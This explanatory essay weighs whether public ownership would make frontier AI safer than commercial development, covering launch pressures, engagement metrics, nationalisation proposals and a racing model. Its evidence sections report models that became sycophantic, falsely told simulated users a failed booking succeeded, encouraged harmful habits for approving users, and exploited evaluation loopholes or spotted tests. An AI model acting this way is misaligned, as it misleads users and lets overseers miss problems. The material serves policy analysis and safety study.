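# Would frontier AI be safer under a public mission than under commercial incentives?

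## What would it mean to take frontier AI out of the market?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. At the end of 2026, a handful of private companies do most of this work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. They sell access to their models, raise money from investors, and compete with one another for customers and investment. Some politicians, economists and researchers want a public body to own or do this work. Several of them care mostly about who gets the money or who holds the power. The narrower safety argument is that a developer that depends on sales and investment will tend to sacrifice care for speed, while one with a public mission would not. A public mission here means a purpose that a law or government sets and public money funds, with no duty to make a profit.

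### From training run to release

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, software has the model predict what comes next in vast amounts of text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, such as computer code that has to run. A large training run occupies data centres for weeks or months, so the executives who allocate computing power decide whether it happens, while researchers make most of the other decisions.

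Testing begins during training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do and check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and for misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that the developers did not intend. Some testers deliberately attack the model, which is called red-teaming. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, says in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies do part of this themselves and hire individuals and small organisations for the rest, but do not generally let competitors take part. The leading companies have also each written and published their own policies on scaling up their models safely, and each company's leadership decides whether a test result is good enough to go on.

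The next step is internal use, in which the developer runs the model inside its own organisation, for example to write code or do research. This often begins well before any customer sees the model, and it is easy to overlook because nothing is sold. Anthropic told prospective investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also said misaligned behaviour at this stage could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems or into the training of future models.

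Deployment means making a model available to users outside the team that built it. Usually the weights stay on the company's servers and customers pay for access, so the company can watch for abuse, change the model or take it down. It can also withhold a finished model from everyone or from all but selected users, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it judged its Mythos model too powerful for immediate public release. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can run and modify the model, and nobody can undo the release. Even when the weights are not published, other developers can copy part of a deployed model's ability by training their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation.

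Executives decide whether to deploy or publish, and they answer to a board and shareholders. At Anthropic, that oversight has an unusual structure. The company is a public benefit corporation, legally obliged to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, while the seven co-founders hold a special share class with 50.1% of the total vote (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Outside shareholders therefore cannot simply vote for a faster launch,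 and any market pressure on Anthropic's decisions comes mainly through the company's need for money.

### What the leading developers answer to

That need is large. OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below its internal expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). (Annualised revenue extends a short period's sales over twelve months. OpenAI does not disclose its method.) Revenue stalled partly because the company's latest model had a cool reception. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, though a source told Forlini that it still has $130 billion on its balance sheet. It plans to list its shares in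 2027.

Anthropic is in a stronger financial position and has already listed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company took in that amount in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times as much as a year earlier. It took in even more in the third quarter alone. When its shares began trading on 19 November, it raised a record $81.3 billion and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had set the previous record in June by raising $75 billion.

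Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, and Mowshowitz puts the figure nearer $800 billion. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. A company in that position has to keep selling, whoever controls the votes. "Commercial incentives" here means the pressure on a developer from revenue targets, investors, product launch cycles and the wish to keep users engaged. Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that capabilities may therefore "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and validate safety measures for them.

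The same filing also points to another cause, racing, which means moving faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first, whether the prize is money, prestige or security. Mowshowitz reads the filing as meaning that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Racing and commercial incentives usually occur together in a private market, and much of the disagreement about public ownership is about which of them causes the harm.

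### Four proposals

The mildest of the main proposals would keep the companies but give the public half of each of the largest ones. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, describes a one-time 50% tax that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others would pay in stock. A federal fund would hold the shares and pay out the proceeds, at first as direct payments to Americans and later also for health care, education and housing. Sanders cites Norway's oil fund and Alaska's annual dividend as precedents, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both suggested public funds with a stake in AI. In the passages he quotes, however, the two companies mention only a share of the wealth, while Sanders also wants voting shares, equal representation on each board, and the power to block decisions that hurt citizens. He had not yet introduced the bill when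 he wrote the article.

For safety, that veto is the new element, and nearly everything else would stay the same. The companies would still sell products and compete for customers, private shareholders would keep the other half, and the government itself would gain when the companies grew. *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It*, published in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, objects that who owns the stock and who decides how the technology develops are separate questions, and notes that Donald Trump has also made a case for a large federal stake. A government board member could block a dangerous launch, but only if that person were willing to do so.

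A second plan would turn the companies into public agencies. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan E. Sanders (not the senator) propose splitting each company in two. The part that invents models would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, with pay in line with the civil service. The part that runs the data centres would become a utility, with local or regional ownership and strictly regulated prices. They expect this to end the rival training runs that companies stage to impress investors, and to redirect work from artificial general intelligence towards useful tools.

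This would remove investors and profit from the two companies, a far bigger change than a public stake. But the plan applies only if financial markets decide that the companies are worthless, and three months after the essay appeared, investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares. Schneier and Sanders also write that market incentives co-opted both companies, which is plausible, but they do not identify a particular safety decision that those incentives changed. They want the public models to be open and transparent but do not say whether that includes the weights. A public agency whose mission is openness would behave very differently from one whose mission is to restrict access to dangerous models.

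Brundage's proposal crosses borders. He calls it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund and manage together. Companies and governments would pool their resources in one civilian project, and they would do so in a deliberate order:

1. They design and build highly secure chips and data centres, so that nobody can steal the weights.
2. They pool their safety research, test one another's models and agree on a plan for scaling up.
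3. They scale AI well beyond human ability, with checks along the way.
4. They distribute the benefits, largely through distilled, weaker versions of the best model.

Brundage puts security and safety ahead of capability because thieves would otherwise take whatever the project built. His main practical reasons for the project concern competition more than profit. Today the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. Companies at similar levels would also fall behind if they paused. A project with a large lead could take its time, and a small, reckless rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely. Brundage also thinks it is wrong in principle for a company to make these decisions for profit, but he objects equally to a single government making them in its national interest.

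He acknowledges that the project could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. It could also concentrate power dangerously, so he wants many parties to share decisions over the centralised technology, perhaps including people chosen by lot. Another weakness he acknowledges is that the United States and China barely trust each other. He leaves open how the participating companies would make money from the results, which matters here because those arrangements could bring back commercial incentives.

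The most complete change would be a national monopoly, in which a country lets only one project, run or controlled by the state, build frontier AI. In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued for something close to this, the nationalisation of parts of the industry. Khanna (2026) summarises their case in *Who should own AI?* before responding to it. They argue that states control nuclear technology because it can destroy a city as well as power one, and that AI may deserve similar treatment if it carries a comparable risk. They add that a few firms are gathering economic power that can become political power, and that decades of publicly funded research laid the groundwork for the technology.

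A state monopoly would remove both shareholders and domestic rivals, and the state could control every step from training to release, but it would have no control over developers abroad. Khanna's main reply to the nuclear comparison is that inspectors can fence off a reactor and count its uranium, whereas AI consists of code and know-how that have already spread across borders, partly through Chinese models that anyone can download. He accepts that the comparison has some merit for the most capable models, as distinct from chips or applications. He writes that nationalising the laboratories that build these models might well make AI safer, but very likely also slower and less capable.

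### The case for leaving it in private hands

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, rejects all of these. He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, or outright government ownership, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks both rest on the mistaken belief that AI is too important for competitive markets. Thierer sees markets as a way to discover which designs and firms will succeed, since nobody knows in advance, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. He argues that officials who co-owned the industry would have to choose winners, while reviews and licences would slow everyone else down. America would then lose the private dynamism that put it ahead of other countries.

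Thierer also expects politics to corrupt the decisions. His strongest source is Alfred Kahn, an economist who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public interest with the interests of the existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board. Thierer also cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He argues that a government with the same hold over an AI company could pressure it to change what its models tell people, and he considers this threat to free speech a central danger. He would address concerns about AI with broad-based taxes or generally applicable rules.

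Thierer says little about accidents or misalignment. He counts reviews and licences as drawbacks, but to someone worried about safety they are much of the reason for public control. His argument is therefore more about the drawbacks of public control than about whether it would work. The exception is the steel plant, where a public owner overrode a commercial decision for its own reasons. A government could likewise have its own reasons to rush a model's release or to delay it.

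### Three claims inside the safety argument

The safety argument for a public mission contains three claims, though supporters tend to present them as one. Any of the three could be false while the others were true.

1. *A public mission would remove a cause of safety shortcuts.* A safety shortcut is a decision to skip, shorten or weaken a safety measure in order to gain time, money or advantage. For this claim to hold, revenue, investors and launch dates must actually lead to such decisions, and rivalry without any profit in it must not lead to the same ones.

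2. *A public mission would make withholding possible.* A company usually has to sell one model to pay for the next, while a developer living on public money could leave a finished model unused and never publish its weights. Since Anthropic held back Mythos as a private company, the claim has to be one of degree: a public developer could withhold more models, or for longer, at a cost that a company could not bear.

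3. *A mission-driven agency would not have an equivalent pressure to ship.* An agency has no quarterly results to report. It does have a budget to defend and political masters who want something to announce, and the claim is true only if these push less hard towards an early launch than customers and shareholders do.

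## How do revenue, investors, launch dates and engagement affect safety decisions today?

Companies seldom explain why they cut a test short or released a model that some of their own staff doubted, so the evidence on safety shortcuts comes mostly from leaks, one unusually frank company post-mortem and laboratory experiments. This evidence is fairly strong for launch dates and engagement. It is more indirect for revenue and investors, because they usually affect the people who test models through deadlines or usage targets.

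### Launch dates

Much of the safety testing can't start until the training run has produced something to test. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't move, testers have less time. A fixed date also makes serious findings harder to address, because they require more training and then another round of tests.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that evaluators sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". Both articles are based on the *Financial Times* report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Some of the reduction may be harmless, since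 automated tests are quick and a modest update needs less checking than a new model.

Some of it is probably harmful, because testing has become harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. They also report a more reassuring case from 2025, when several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still launched the models, but the test results led them to add safeguards first.

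Safety documentation can slip as well, and few customers notice when it does, though they notice a late product. Developers usually describe a model's tests and known risks in a system card or model card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. When a card is late, outsiders cannot check the tests at the time the public first gets the model, though the delay does not prove that anyone skipped a test. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most risk management remains voluntary.

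### Engagement

Before a full launch, a company often runs an A/B test, in which it gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Within days, the company has precise figures on how often people click thumbs up, which answer they prefer and whether they come back. If the new version gives worse advice, the damage to someone's marriage or finances may appear months later, and the company does not measure it.

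OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, is the best-documented case. The company began the rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April staff could see the problem, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

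The first part of OpenAI's explanation concerns training. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards higher scores. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

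OpenAI's automated evaluations and A/B test of the GPT-4o update looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the good results. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes gave too little detail about the changes. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

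A *New York Times* investigation gives a harsher account. According to The Decoder's summary, daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's key measures of success. A candidate labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. The difference matters because launching despite a specific warning is worse than launching despite vague unease. In both accounts, usage figures outweighed the judgement of the staff responsible for noticing such problems.

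Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which carries the same investigation, says OpenAI "turned a dial" that raised usage and put some users at risk. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company watches whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. People often do return for that reason, but they also return to a chatbot that flatters them, so the company can't tell from the return rate alone whether ChatGPT is useful or flattering.

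Companion apps depend on engagement even more, because the relationship with the chatbot is the product. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of talking to its chatbots, and she alleged that the company had designed the app to make him dependent on it. A year later Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. Garcia's allegations are not findings, and outsiders cannot tell how much the company knew about the danger. But it could have kept minors out of these chats from the start, and it acted only after lawsuits and public criticism.

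### What training for approval does to a model

Experiments can isolate a cause in a way that company cases cannot, since many things change in one update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained a small model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They note that such feedback costs a developer nothing and that satisfied users are good for business.

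In one of the four settings, a user asks the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give the model lower ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In a second setting, users discussed problems such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the habit when that earned approval, even if only 2% of the simulated users rewarded it. The model identified those users from hints about their character and responded properly to everyone else.

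The obvious remedies worked poorly. When Williams and colleagues mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, even though the model's scores on public safety tests improved. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. A developer watching average scores could easily have missed these problems. The main weakness is that other language models played the users, so the experiment shows what feedback training can produce but gives little evidence of how often it happens in real products.

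El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested competition for an audience more directly. They had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news events. The model wrote two versions of each item, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then had each trained model compete against its original on new items and used another AI model to check the texts for harmful content.

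The gains in popularity were modest. After training with the second variant, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's in about 56% of contests, its campaign statements won 55%, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5%. Harmful content rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. The table shows the percentage of texts with each problem before and after training with the second variant.

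| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

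El and Zou's headline figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became more accurate. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose by almost a fifth on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Like the simulated audience, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications more than simulated users do, because real users can check facts elsewhere.

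The election results are relevant to public ownership because training for votes increased disinformation in much the same way as training for sales increased misrepresentation, even though a candidate has no shareholders. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of seeking an audience's approval, which a government might do even without a profit motive.

Unlike these simulations, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied real people and real products in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side about half the time. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot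 were about 25% more convinced afterward that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people also trusted the flattering models more and were more willing to use them again. A developer that makes its model less flattering may therefore lose users to one that doesn't.

Not all user feedback teaches models to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), examined three large collections of human judgements on AI answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the gap was often largest when the user was right. The preference also depended on how the judgements were gathered. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website that ranks models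 favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while participants in a collection designed to represent people from several countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company can therefore reduce flattery by asking different people different questions, if it is willing to release a model that some users like less.

### Revenue and advertising

A subscription business needs people to keep paying, and an advertising business needs them to keep looking at the screen. Advertising is the bigger worry for a chatbot because advertisers also care what it recommends. A model that learned from purchases could start to misdescribe products, as El and Zou's model did.

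When OpenAI declared a "code red" in December 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to speed up improvements to ChatGPT and delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Within days, its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was promising an exciting series of releases, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI put off a new source of revenue to keep its users, which suggests that engagement came first and that advertising would follow. The company began testing advertisements in the United States in February 2026 and said that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

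Nothing in these reports shows that OpenAI dropped a safety measure during the code red, but the priorities carry a known risk. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* lists personalisation among the urgent improvements, along with speed and reliability. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Training a model to be warmer, which also makes a product more pleasant, carries a similar risk. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training raised error rates by about 7.6 percentage points, and by about 11 when the user had stated a false belief. A company can pursue either improvement in good faith and still produce a model that tells people what they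 want to hear.

### Investors

Investors affect safety mainly by paying for computing power in advance, which puts the company under pressure to deliver the growth they expect. They rarely have a say in individual launches. Anthropic's purchase commitments and OpenAI's unfinished funding round are examples of this pressure. The *New York Times* investigation describes the same pressure at OpenAI, where, until its AI achieves something spectacular, success partly means turning ChatGPT into a lucrative business with ever more users and paying customers.

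The clearest case of investors obtaining a change is OpenAI's restructuring. SoftBank, the Japanese group behind OpenAI's 2025 funding round, disclosed that the round could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. That October, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint the board. The restructuring affected who makes safety decisions and who profits from them, but it is not an example of a company skipping a test.

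However, investors can evidently tolerate some caution, at least from a company whose sales have grown more than tenfold in a year. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in the same year that it listed its shares, and investors still gave it a record sum. It is much less clear whether they would tolerate such caution from a company with flat revenue.

### Why a sensible company might still ship

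Suppose a company has finished a model and could spend another month testing it. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the delay would cost the company $1 billion and lower the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay is then worth $5 billion to society (1% of $500 billion). But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the delay is worth just $0.5 billion to the company. That is half of what the delay would cost, so the company releases the model without the extra testing.

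No one in this example is reckless or mistaken about the danger. More generally, the company waits only if

*s* × *p* × *H* > *C*

where *s* is the share of the harm that it would bear, *p* the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of delay to the company. With the figures above, it would have to bear more than a fifth of the damage before waiting paid. Economists call this a market failure: one party makes the choice, and others bear most of the cost. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes the industry in these terms, with widely spread risks and concentrated rewards.

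The example leaves out what users lose by waiting a month for a useful model. That loss could exceed the company's own, for example if the model would speed up medical research. Shipping without the delay would be better for society only if users' loss reached $4 billion, on top of the company's $1 billion.

The company's share of the harm is small for several reasons. It cannot pay more than it has, so a firm with $50 billion in assets could never bear more than a tenth of a $500 billion loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Much of Anthropic's stock market value consists of expected future sales, and a disaster that Anthropic had caused would destroy a good part of that value, leaving less to pay for the harm. Courts may also fail to trace the harm to one model, or the government may pay for it.

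A public developer would lose no sales during the delay, so *C* would probably be lower. But it would not automatically bear more of the harm, because taxpayers, not its officials, would pay any damages it owed. In this calculation, the advantage of public ownership comes mostly from lowering the cost of delay.

### When safety pays

Supporters of private development reply that unsafe products are bad for business. A bank or hospital will not keep buying a model that leaks records or invents figures. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies three commercial reasons to work on safety: it protects a company's reputation with customers and recruits, helps the company comply with regulation, and can make the product more useful. For example, researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique, and it also made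 models much better at giving helpful answers.

The same formula shows why this can be enough. Imagine a coding model with a fault that deletes customers' files. Delaying the release by a week would cost $50 million and lower the chance of a $1 billion loss by 20 percentage points. Customers would know which product failed and could sue or cancel their contracts, so the company would bear perhaps 80% of the loss. Waiting would therefore save the company an expected $160 million, more than the $50 million cost of the delay, so it waits. The GPT-4o affair partly fits this pattern. OpenAI began the full rollback four days after the rollout started, once the flattery was obvious.

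Trout (2025) similarly concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces reinforce legal liability for small risks and for product accidents, in which the harm falls on the customer. They do much less about catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. If a criminal planned an epidemic with a model's help, the people killed would not have chosen the product, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere. Developers also partly share a reputation. After an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the public would distrust every developer, so the one responsible would bear only part of the damage to the industry.

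When harms are rare, a company can skip a precaution for years without an accident, and its executives may conclude that the precaution was unnecessary. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of start-ups. When harms are diffuse, the people affected may never complain. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering answers more highly, so a company guided by customer satisfaction would have gone in the wrong direction.

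Safety research shows a similar gap. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were about making better use of human feedback, which also improves products. They found no papers on dangers from many AI systems interacting, two on designs that would be safe from the outset, and one on deliberately building misaligned models to study them. They expected companies to have little reason to do more in these areas, but Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models. The values of founders and employees, which Delaney and colleagues left out of their analysis, probably help explain why.

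Insurance could make AI companies pay for more of their rare, large risks before a disaster happens. An insurer can charge more for a dangerous practice, inspect the company or refuse to cover it. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, does not expect this to happen by itself, because ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic risks and insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers. He wants a law that requires the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. Such a law would make developers pay for more of the harm they are expected to cause, while leaving them privately owned.

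## Is the cause profit, or the race between developers?

Today's frontier developers both seek profit and face rivals, so either profit or racing could explain a safety shortcut at any of them. Changing one condition at a time helps separate the two explanations. The table shows what should happen to shortcuts in four situations, first if profit were the only cause and then if racing were.

| | With rivals | Without rivals |
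|---|---|---|
| Seeks profit | If profit is the cause: shortcuts. If racing is the cause: shortcuts. | If profit is the cause: shortcuts. If racing is the cause: none. |
| Does not seek profit | If profit is the cause: none. If racing is the cause: shortcuts. | If profit is the cause: none. If racing is the cause: none. |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all seek profit and all have rivals, so their conduct alone can't show whether profit or the race is the cause. Supporters of a national monopoly hope for a developer with neither a profit motive nor rivals. But if foreign developers keep competing, the monopoly will have rivals but no profit motive, and whether that is any safer depends on which explanation is right.

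The two causes also reinforce each other. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to test for another month, the company shipped because the delay would have cost it $1 billion and saved only $0.5 billion in expected damages. Much of that $1 billion would come from customers leaving for another developer. Without a rival, most of them would wait, and the delay might cost only $0.3 billion, some of it for data centres the company has to pay for in the meantime. That is less than the $0.5 billion saved, so the same company would finish the tests, even though it wanted profit just as much.

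### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability score, which measures how good it is at the work, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its overall score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest overall score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

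A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the other team winning. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Let *L* be the leader's advantage in capability and *S* the leader's safety level. To overtake, the other team has to choose a safety level just below *S* − *L*. It then wins, and its AI works with a probability of about *S* − *L*, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *S*, and the team that lost gets *S* × (1 − *e*) on average. So it prefers to overtake when

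*S* − *L* > *S* × (1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *S* > *L*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the other team a reason to overtake. It therefore chooses

*S* = *L*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The leader can't simply be more careful, because the other team would then have a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 when enmity was 0.5, the other team could win by dropping to just under 0.6, for a payoff of about 0.6, whereas staying behind would be worth only 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5). The leader would then cut its own precautions in reply. Even though both teams understand the danger, they would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.4, where the other team gets 0.2 whether it overtakes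 or stays behind, and so has no reason to go further.

Armstrong and colleagues also average over many possible leads by drawing each team's capability at random. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formula gives a 67% chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these to 42% and 67%, so five moderately hostile teams are about as dangerous as two very hostile ones. They were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities increases the danger. If the two very hostile teams knew nobody's capability, not even their own, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 50%. A public developer that reported its progress openly could therefore make a hostile race more dangerous, although openness might build trust and reduce the enmity.

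The model's main limitation for this question is that precautions have no downside for a team except that they set it back in the race. A team with no rivals therefore always chooses complete safety, even if it is greedy. The model shows that racing would be enough to cause shortcuts, but it can't show that profit is harmless. Testing that would also require counting the money a company loses through delay, even when it has no competitors.

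### What makes a team mind losing

The calculation is the same whatever the reason for the enmity. A company minds losing because its customers and investors would go elsewhere. A government minds because the winner might gain a military advantage, and a scientist might mind because someone else would get the credit. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a similar race in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, and note that the winner of a race for a vaccine can gain political influence and reputation as well as money.

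Profit and national rivalry thus both count as enmity in the formula, so removing profit helps only if no other source of enmity replaces it. Two companies with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2 between them have a 60% chance of disaster. If they became agencies of two friendly governments and their enmity fell to 0.2, that chance would fall to zero. If the two governments were enemies and the enmity rose to 1, it would rise to 80%.

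A safety mission can raise enmity too, because a team that thinks its rival is reckless has good reason to fear that the rival will win. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a reason of this kind for building AI at all in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that not building it would either deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Public ownership would not remove that motive, and a state developer would probably feel it more strongly.

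### OpenAI as a non-profit

OpenAI is the closest thing to a test of a leading developer without a profit motive. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In 2017 Sam Altman explained the choice by saying "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Opponents of the company's later restructuring quote him in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*.

OpenAI had a rival from the start, because its founders did not want Google to be the only organisation with advanced AI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about a competitive race without time for adequate precautions, and promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first (quoted in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In the model's terms, OpenAI was promising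 zero enmity towards any rival it trusted, though it has never announced that it has found one.

The non-profit was cautious at times. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse, and did not release it until that November. But systems in those years were weak and hardly anyone was paying for them, so the non-profit gave up little by being cautious.

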